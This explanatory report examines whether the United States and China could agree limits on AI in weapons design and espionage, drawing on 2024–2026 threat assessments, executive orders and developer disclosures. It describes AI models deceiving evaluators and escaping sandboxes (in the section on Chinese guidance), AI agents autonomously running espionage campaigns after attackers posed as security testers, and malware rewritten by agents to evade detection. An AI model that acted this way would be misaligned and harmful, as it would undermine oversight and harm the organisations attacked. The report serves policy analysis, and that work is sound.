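# Arms control between great powers for AI in weapons development and intelligence

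## What counts as a limit on AI between rival powers?

In arms control, rivals agree to limit the possession, building, testing or use of a military capability. The United States and the Soviet Union began applying it to long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. According to the strategy magazine War on the Rocks (2026), a growing number of experts want the United States and China to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The worry is that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, could help a rival government design weapons, break into computer networks and sift intelligence. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither step restricts what either government may build.

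Rival powers can agree to arms control without being friends. In a 1961 book, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin found "strong elements of mutual interest" between potential enemies, who both want to avoid a war that neither seeks, to hold down the cost and risk of the competition, and to contain the violence if war comes anyway. Their definition of arms control is the most widely used, according to *Defining Arms Control* (2009) on the blog Arms Control Wonk. One example of arms control between rivals is New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Until it expired in February 2026, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Daase and Kuhn's *The Foundations of Arms Control*.

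### The vocabulary

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. The usual example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which gave the two governments a way to communicate in a crisis but left both arsenals unchanged.

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals. States carried out almost 6,000 on-site inspections under the treaty, according to NATO's *Conventional arms control*. States also check from outside with their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods, which diplomats call national technical means.

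Definitions differ on whether confidence-building counts as arms control. NATO includes agreements that only make military activity more transparent, so its definition would cover the 2026 dialogue. War on the Rocks excludes the dialogue because it restrains nobody and has no means of verification or enforcement. The narrower definition is more helpful here because, under the broader one, two governments could claim to have AI arms control while building whatever they liked.

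Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, in an example from a second War on the Rocks article, can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control can still work for such technology, depending on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one and how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. States need closer monitoring to catch a violation when the two uses look alike, but close monitoring of a widespread technology exposes secrets unrelated to weapons.

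AI looks bad on both counts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and civilian AI are the same technology put to different uses, whereas civilian reactors use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. That argument is too sweeping to apply to every possible agreement. The second War on the Rocks article places large training clusters between the easy and the hard cases, because thousands of advanced chips in one place make a physical installation. An inspector may be able to find the building a program runs in even without a way to see what the program is for.

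### What an agreement could limit

Governments could restrict what goes into a model, the model itself, access to it, or what people do with it.

Much of the attention has gone to limiting the inputs to AI development, particularly computing power. Developers train frontier models on specialised chips, and the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is called training compute. Under the scheme in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, track new chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would let developers get round the ceiling, and check one another's compliance. The scheme limits compute for practical reasons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that training algorithms are hard to quantify, and that the number of parameters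 in a model (roughly, its size) tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor. Drafters would still have to choose a unit, because a threshold can apply to total operations, which measure the size of a training run, or to operations per second, which measure the speed of the hardware (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

AI would keep improving under a compute ceiling because training data and algorithms get better. Finke (2026) points this out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which uses such a ceiling as its model agreement. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer at the ceiling could reach a level that would have required eight times the ceiling when the agreement was signed. Proposals therefore provide for periodic updates to the threshold. For the same reason, *The Closing Window* would restrict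 research, which is far more intrusive than counting a rival's chips.

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run and alter. A rule on the model itself might require developers to guard the weights against theft, forbid them to release very capable models as open-weight models (those with public weights), or ban particular abilities, such as designing pathogens. Abilities are awkward to write into an agreement because someone has to test for them and a government can always dispute the test.

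Limits on access leave the model in place but control who can use it. When inference (running a trained model to get answers or actions) happens on the developer's own servers, the developer can screen customers or turn them away. But a customer can still copy some of the model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

Limits on use restrict what AI may do, but not which chips or models a country may have. In 2024, for example, the United States and China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The think tank CNAS (2022) judged a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but saw room for prohibiting or regulating specific uses. Such limits burden civilian users least, but they are hard to check from outside because the same chips can run both permitted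 and forbidden tasks. *The Closing Window* argues for acting early because, once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference itself, either looking for work such as biological weapons development or confirming that the chips run only approved models, which would be much more expensive than not training the model.

### Three risks that official language merges

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "new national security considerations". The Chinese account of the September summit refers to preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI". Either phrase could cover the use of AI by a rival's laboratory to design a warhead, by a rival's agency to read government email, or by a small group seeking help with a pathogen. A deal that addresses one of these uses may not address the others.

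A rival state that uses AI to design weapons poses the classic problem of arms control. Daase and Kuhn describe this problem as a collaboration game in which each party can gain by cheating while the other complies, even after both have signed. Limits therefore have to be mutual, and each side will want verification. But the limits need not mention AI. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, regardless of how they were designed. Where a new weapon would be visible in testing or deployment, governments may do better to limit the weapon rather than the tools used to design it. This works less well for weapons that can stay hidden until they are used, such as hostile software. Limits on those would have to apply earlier, to the model or its inputs.

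Spying fits this pattern badly because there is no stockpile to count, and a government that opened its intelligence work to inspection would reveal what it was trying to protect. Arms control also depends on intelligence. National technical means are intelligence methods, and Daase and Kuhn list better knowledge of an adversary's forces among the things that can make war less likely. A ban on AI in intelligence work, if anyone could enforce it, would make every other limit harder to police. The remaining options are narrower. Rival powers could agree to leave certain targets alone, perhaps the networks that control nuclear weapons, and to set up ways to talk when an operation goes wrong or an AI-written report misleads someone. The risk-reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 are a precedent. In 2013, according to War on the Rocks, the United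 States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises.

Washington and Beijing are largely on the same side when AI spreads weapons knowledge to smaller states or private groups. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better or faster someone does a task with AI than with the other tools available. The agreement that fits this problem is non-proliferation, which aims to limit how many actors hold a weapon, whereas arms control usually limits what the existing holders have. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on non-proliferation in the 1960s while their own arms race went on, and this led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An AI version might set common standards for guarding model weights, screening users and deciding which models to publish. Neither power would have to cap its own military use of AI, and each would have less to gain from cheating,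 since releasing a dangerous model can hurt the country that released it. Other countries would object, because non-proliferation always divides "haves" from "have nots", as Daase and Kuhn observe, and the have-nots would want the same AI technology for their hospitals and factories.

AI for weapons development and AI for intelligence run on the same kinds of chips. A country that denies a rival chips to slow its weapons laboratory also slows its intelligence agencies and universities, so the rival has reason to doubt any narrow purpose the country gives for the restriction.

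### Export controls, pledges and treaties

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before goods, software, technology or access go to foreigners. One government can impose or repeal it without the other country's consent, so it is not an agreed limit between rivals. Specialists differ over whether one-sided measures count as arms control. "Unilateral arms control is an oxymoron," according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*. Daase and Kuhn accept unilateral arms control and give as an example the American removal of thousands of tactical nuclear weapons from Europe after the Cold War. In that case the United States limited its own weapons, whereas an export control on chips or models restricts others. Export controls are the usual tool of non-proliferation, and they may give a government something to trade in a negotiation.

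A political pledge is a public commitment without legal force, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Daase and Kuhn explain that governments choose pledges when they want to move quickly, avoid a ratification fight at home, or keep a way out in case conditions change. Pledges have a clear appeal for AI, which changes by the month.

A treaty binds its parties under international law, which also governs how they may leave. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a party to a treaty without an exit clause may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Many treaties have an exit clause, usually with a notice period.

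An agreement does not have to be legally binding to include inspections. The Vienna Document, under which European and North American states share information about their armed forces, is politically but not legally binding, yet it has led to thousands of inspections and visits. The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty but has no standing verification regime. Legal force also does not guarantee that an agreement will last. According to NATO, Russia suspended its participation in the European conventional forces treaty in 2007 and left in 2023. The United States withdrew from the Open Skies treaty, which permitted unarmed observation flights, in 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

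### Why the United States and China, and where Russia comes in

The subject centres on the United States and China because they make the most capable models. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" when explaining the proposed incident channel. A ceiling on frontier training would be close to useless unless both accepted it, because together they account for most of those now able to break it.

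Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it important to limits on AI in nuclear systems, but it matters much less to limits on training compute. No treaty has replaced the limits in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, which lapsed in February 2026. War on the Rocks describes the period since as a tripolar nuclear age, with China as the third pole and little interest among the great powers in new agreements. A rule on AI in early warning or launch decisions that bound only the United States and China would leave out Russia, with which the United States has spent half a century trying to avoid accidental nuclear war.

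### "SI" in American documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their official communications. He has complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Under the order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, SI means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including spam filters. Trump also asked for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days, and the meaning could change if Congress adopts one.

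Elsewhere "superintelligence", normally one word, means AI far beyond human ability. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in early December 2026 Trump praised "super intelligence" as the more accurate term for AI. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, using the word in this sense of AI far beyond human ability. Some federal web pages use both "SI" and "AI", and California's governor has told state agencies to keep "AI".

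The summit papers use two names for the same dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. The White House says that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, saying that the United States was committed to "dialogue on super intelligence". He meant AI in general, including the systems already in use.

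## How do governments describe the risk to weapons and intelligence?

American intelligence agencies have told Congress that AI may help people design weapons, but they have not said publicly whose weapons, what kind or how soon. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report on dangers to the United States that the law requires every year, devotes half a sentence to the subject. It credits AI with the "potential to aid in weapons and systems design" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Presidential documents go into more detail about testing models for dangerous abilities, while recent Chinese guidance warns of models that escape their developers' control. These documents say very little about spying beyond warning that foreigners want to steal American AI.

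### American threat assessments, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, US intelligence agencies mentioned new chemical weapons and AI-generated computer viruses, along with deepfakes and misinformation, among the possible unintended consequences of advances in AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the chemical weapons as hypothetical. The agencies also described Chinese work on drug discovery that uses a model to predict how a compound might behave in the body. Such predictions would also be useful to a weapons chemist, but the agencies did not make that connection. In 2025, according to Defense One, they were more concerned with Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, and with China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

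By 2026 AI had its own section, ahead of the chapters on military, cyber and nuclear threats. The agencies wrote that armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting. They listed weapons design as a potential use, along with offensive and defensive cyber operations and more autonomous uncrewed vehicles. They said that in intelligence work AI "allows analysts to rapidly make sense of immense datasets" and come up with new ideas on hard national security questions. They added that all these uses carry risks that need careful engineering before anyone deploys the systems widely.

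The agencies describe AI-assisted targeting as something that has happened, AI-assisted analysis as something that is happening, and AI-assisted weapons design as a possibility. Their word for the design risk, "potential", could mean anything from a remote chance to a near certainty. They did not attach a probability to it, although they routinely do so for other risks in the report. They judged that hostile cyber operations would "almost certainly" continue, and that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" know how to make and use traditional biological agents. They also forecast that the number of missiles threatening US territory would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

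The assessment also doesn't mention AI in the two chapters where a reader would look for it, on cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction. The cyber chapter covers Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean operations, and the weapons chapter lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing among the advances that could lead to new biological threats. The agencies may have had no firm evidence that AI was helping a rival's weapons programme. But they also offered policymakers more information in a classified setting, and the assessment mainly covers the coming year, much less time than it takes to design and field a missile.

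Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, made the clause about weapons design sound more ominous when she presented the report to Congress. Her Senate statement of 18 March, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), and her House statement of 19 March, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), are nearly identical on AI. In both she warned that adopting AI at scale "poses serious risks", repeated the words about weapons design and targeting, and said that these underscored "the risk and likely threats that could manifest on the battlefield". She left out the benefit to intelligence analysts. Just before the warning in the House, she also called China the most capable competitor in AI. A listener could easily have concluded that the agencies had assessed China's use of AI to design weapons, but the written report contains no such assessment.

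Gabbard also linked AI to cyber threats more directly than the report's cyber chapter does. She expected AI to accelerate these threats, with attackers and defenders both using it to work faster. She cited as evidence an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort data from governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. Defense One called the operation China-run, but Gabbard named no country. Extortion is usually done for money, so the case is better evidence of what criminals can do with AI than of espionage by a rival state. The written assessment is vaguer about state operations than it might be. The National Interest (2026) gave its cyber analysis a strong grade overall but complained that the agencies hedged on adversaries' specific current operations.

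Politics probably shaped the assessments as well. At the 2024 hearing, senior officials discussed the use of AI in election interference and propaganda. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told the committee that Russia was using AI in its influence efforts in Ukraine. Defense One found no meaningful mention of such uses in the 2026 report or hearing, after two years in which Republicans and the Trump administration had dismantled efforts against misinformation. Russia and China were still spreading AI-made propaganda. The space the assessment gives a threat, including AI in weapons design, is therefore a poor guide to how much that threat has grown.

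### Presidential documents, 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration described the AI abilities that worried it in much more detail. Its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) called for tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were meant to show whether the models could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on their own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. The Energy Department, which maintains the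 American nuclear stockpile, also had 120 days to prepare tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

An order to test for a danger implies that officials considered it plausible, but not that they had found it in a model. The drafters wrote of abilities that "might pose a threat to national security", without specifying whether the threat would come from a rival government or a private group. The source of the threat affects what a test should measure. A small group could benefit from a model that explains standard laboratory methods. A state weapons laboratory already employs people who know those methods, so a model would help only if it could do something the staff could not, or do their work much faster.

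The drafters also saw that foreigners could misconstrue chemical and biological evaluations as "offensive capability development", and asked for safeguards to prevent anyone from doing so. To learn whether a model can help make a pathogen, officials have to ask it the questions a weapons programme would ask and have experts check the answers. A foreign intelligence service that learned of this work but not its purpose might well report it as a weapons programme.

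The memorandum's discussion of foreign intelligence services is mostly about the theft of AI rather than its use for spying. Foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI advances, the Biden administration wrote, and have in the past collected American science through research partnerships, investments, insiders and cyber espionage. This is much firmer than the memorandum's language about weapons. A passage on American secrets comes closer to the use of AI for spying. It says that AI systems have already shown that they can extract hidden information from redacted and anonymised data, so agencies must consider what this means for declassification. A rival could apply the same methods to documents that the United States has already released. The public memorandum says little else about how adversaries might use AI, because the plans for countering such uses are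 in a classified annex.

President Trump's administration set out its approach in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's section on the national security risks of frontier models follows its sections on stopping rivals from getting advanced chips. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), by Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, welcomes the section and quotes its statement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". This is a cautious forecast, and the risks it covers include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. As researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out, the plan also recommends that government agencies monitor foreign frontier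 AI projects. Much of that monitoring would presumably be intelligence work, so the plan treats intelligence partly as a way to respond to the risks.

The executive order of June 2026 is narrower. The only abilities it requires agencies to measure are "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA consults other officials and uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence for new models. Much of the rest concerns cyber defence. Agencies are to protect federal networks, help rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and patch software flaws together. The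 order refers to theft by "adversaries" without naming a country, and does not mention weapons design or biology.

In under two years, the abilities that presidents ordered agencies to test went from cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear to cyber alone. Officials may still have been worried about the others, since the order does not withdraw the 2025 plan. It more likely focuses on cyber because those threats have an obvious remedy. If the government sees a model a month early, it can find and fix some of the software flaws that attackers would exploit. Early access to an American model offers no comparable protection against a warhead that a rival designs with its own model.

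### China, Britain and Russia

China's newest guidance for AI developers, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), covers several ways people could lose control of a model. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these include models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments. The framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it has no legal force. On 1 September 2026, China's cyberspace regulator also called for vigilance about frontier models that get round sandboxes, the closed environments meant to restrict what a system can reach.

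A model can escape human control without anyone intending harm, so this danger is separate from misuse by a rival state or a private group. Either government can therefore raise it without accusing the other. American officials have expressed the same concern. The U.S. Intelligence Community said it was essential that people keep control of AI, and Gabbard told the Senate about machines that may threaten to "autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

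In the previous version of the framework, from September 2025, TC260 did warn that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn how to design and make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

Beijing has been much less willing to discuss AI as a threat from one power to another. On 14 September 2026, Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about calls to slow the development of frontier models. It also asked about a claim by Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten US security. A spokesman replied that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Zhao told The Indian Express that this was a response to the framing, not a position on any particular way of slowing development. The spokesman also did not say how the Chinese armed forces use AI.

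American officials emphasize different risks when they deal with China directly. In the 2026 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies described China as the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that other powers' progress was challenging American security advantages. Around the September talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the two sides needed to discuss uncontrollable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and non-state actors, including cyber threats, neither of which covers a Chinese or American laboratory using AI to design a missile.

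British officials have been more specific about how AI would help attackers. In January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years, partly because attackers would be able to analyse stolen data faster. Unlike the American clause on weapons design, this forecast includes a probability and a deadline, so anyone can compare it with what happened.

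The best-known Russian statement treats AI broadly, as a source of national power. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly. On this view, a rival's lead in AI is dangerous however the rival uses it, so banning one use would not remove the danger.

### The same use in different hands

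In its policy documents, the American government objects far more to what rivals might do with AI than to the uses themselves. The Biden administration recalled in its 2024 memorandum how American institutions had pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion and "unleashed these hard-won breakthroughs on the battlefield". It then recalled how they had countered adversaries who tried to use the latest technology "for their own advantage". In June 2026 the White House likewise made it policy both to protect American technology from adversaries and to cultivate America's own "advanced AI-enabled capabilities". These aims are consistent for a government that wants to stay ahead, but a Chinese official would find little in either document to suggest that Washington would keep AI out of its own weapons laboratories.

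The double standard is clearest in intelligence. In their 2026 assessment, the agencies welcomed AI as a way for their analysts to get through enormous amounts of data. They also wrote that foreign hackers keep attacking American networks partly for the "unmatched intelligence collection value". If AI helps American analysts get through their data, it should also help a Chinese analyst with millions of stolen files, but the agencies did not draw that conclusion in public. They came closest when they observed that drones combined with commercial imagery and AI could give many militaries real-time surveillance and targeting.

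Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA, which also spies on foreign networks, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered. Knowing that a model is good at finding software flaws is useful for both jobs. A foreign government could see an American safety test as giving American hackers a month's head start. The order sets requirements on confidentiality and use for the government's access to models, but the White House did not specify whether these would rule out intelligence operations.

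The documents barely discuss what happens when AI gets intelligence wrong. The Biden administration told defence and intelligence agencies to take account of inaccurate outputs and "threats to analytic integrity" when they use AI tools, but treated this as a matter for their internal procedures. Such errors could be more than an internal matter between nuclear powers, because a false AI-written report of an attack would endanger both the country wrongly accused and the country that believed the report.

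Intelligence agencies have good reason to say so little, since details could expose their sources and tools. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much AI has changed espionage, and for diplomats to propose limits on it. None of these documents contains an offer by American officials to give up any kind of AI-assisted spying on a rival.

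## What evidence is there that AI helps weapons work and espionage?

The public evidence that AI helps a rival is strongest for hacking and weakest for nuclear weapons. In a British government test, AI models broke into a hardened simulated network without human help, and one developer has caught state-linked spies using its models against real targets. Several groups have used AI to write software for missiles and drones, but nobody has publicly shown how much it helped them. Officials rarely publish the evidence behind their warnings, so most of what outsiders know comes from AI developers and government testers.

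How much AI helps a novice is a poor guide to how much it helps a state programme that already employs experts. For a weapons laboratory, much depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up. Suppose a missile takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on design and eight on building and testing. An AI that halves the design time shortens the total to nine years. Nearly all the work in a hacking operation happens on computers, so the same speedup can shorten most of the operation.

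### Cyber operations

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from its hardest hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on three OpenAI models' attempts to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one more short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

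Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were given only this objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

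Several conditions made the job easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to intruders. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could skip the early step of breaking into the outward-facing machines and reach protected services directly.

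Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The pace of improvement is easier to establish than the danger to any particular network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI simulation, of a small and weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports progress on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and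 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also removed safeguards that a criminal who buys access from OpenAI would have to get past. This makes the test less realistic for most criminals but more realistic for a government, which can train its own model without them. A major intelligence agency already employs people who can break into company networks, so AI would probably help it mainly by letting it attempt more break-ins. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000. Novices may not have to wait long for models without safeguards, since anyone can remove them from an open-weight model. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. It later measured a smaller gap, but that was before the latest jump in ability.

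Real operations are less controlled than tests, but they show what attackers choose to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help by claiming that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own.

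That percentage describes how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, but it does not measure uplift. A state-sponsored group could have assigned people to the same 30 targets. The campaign is good evidence that AI saved such a group work, but much weaker evidence that AI let it reach targets it could not have reached otherwise.

A Russian operation shows more clearly what an experienced intelligence service can gain from AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) connects it with Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the software behind a drone's vision system. They also had AI agents test their malware against security products and rewrite any that was detected until it passed. Defenders normally slow a spy down by detecting a tool and forcing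 its owner to build another, but with automation the rebuilding took little effort. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel wi-fi, in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part of the account.

Other cases are harder to classify as the work of either novices or states. Anthropic also found Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two of them were undergraduates. They automated a search for unknown flaws in network equipment, which turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and used 13 AI agents to collect public material on subjects such as US military contracts. But the group carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If so, victims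 will find it harder to tell a rival government's operation from a private one, and to judge whether a government has broken a pledge of restraint.

Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and it chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how common such operations are. It also favours keeping advanced chips from China, which gives it a policy interest in the threat it describes, though neither point makes the cases false.

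### Who carried out the August 2025 extortion?

A criminal rather than the Chinese government appears to have run the data-extortion operation that Gabbard mentioned to Congress in March 2026. Anthropic (2025), whose coding tool the attacker used, blamed a "sophisticated cybercriminal" who targeted at least 17 organisations. The tool harvested login details, broke into networks, chose which data to steal, and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000, as well as Anthropic's view that AI let one person work like an entire criminal team.

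Defense One's account of the Senate hearing attributed the operation to China, but Gabbard spoke only of "cyber actors", and CNN's broadcast transcript (2026) has the same words. Defense One may have confused the case with the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, which did involve a Chinese state-sponsored group. Unless the agencies release evidence of a Chinese connection, the extortion should be classified as crime rather than espionage.

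The same disclosures include a clear case of AI helping a novice. Someone selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy could not get its core components to work without Claude, according to Anthropic. Help for novices can also help a state. North Korea's government earns money by placing workers in remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. It used to train these workers for years, and a shortage of trained people limited the scheme. Claude eased that shortage by enabling people who could not write basic code to pass interviews and keep the jobs.

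### Codebreaking

An agency that breaks a rival's encryption can read messages it intercepted years earlier. Gabbard warned the Senate that quantum computers could break the encryption protecting financial, health and government information, but she did not connect this with AI. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards for encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Both rely on hard geometric problems in lattices, which are grids with many dimensions.

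AI could help codebreakers by finding a faster way to solve the mathematical problems that encryption relies on. Suppose a model found a method that let a quantum computer solve them in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size *n*, an exponential method might take 2^*n* steps, and a quasi-polynomial one *n*^(log₂ *n*). When *n* is 1,024, the number of steps has 309 digits for the exponential method and 31 for the quasi-polynomial one. The new method could be a large theoretical advance and still be impractical, because no computer could carry out that many steps.

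A novice could not use a method of this kind because it would require a powerful quantum computer and a store of intercepted messages. Only a few states are likely to have both. Their codebreakers might already know of similar methods, so even a published discovery would not prove that they had gained anything from it.

Models can already sustain long mathematical work. According to Anthropic, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this is evidence of mathematical skill but not of an ability to break codes.

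### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

In December 2025 the British government summarised two years of testing by its AI Security Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The laboratory finding is more important, because making a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. It is evidence that AI helps novices with particular tasks, but those tasks are only a small part of making a weapon, and the finding does not measure how much AI would help a trained weapons scientist.

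Anthropic has shifted the focus of its assessments from novices towards experts. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as a precaution after the model's test results improved. The company now says that its 2025 models fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. By September 2026 it could no longer give that assurance about its current models, because the evidence was "no longer certain". This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has observed a model giving experts such help. Its risk report also assesses the production of novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat, which a state programme with experts would be better placed than a novice to attempt.

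The biological cases Anthropic published in September 2026 all involve working scientists. In one, researchers had prepared a grant application for work on a virus at a military research institute, and Anthropic's filters blocked their requests. The platform they used served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and its operator later sent refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. The filters confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged Claude's help mainly clerical. A third user had a stronger model, Opus 5, draft an entire grant application in about an hour.

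Anthropic did not allege that any of these scientists intended harm. The same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist using the model may not know which. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Usage records can therefore show that experts at state institutions want American models and save time with them, without showing that a weapons programme has benefited.

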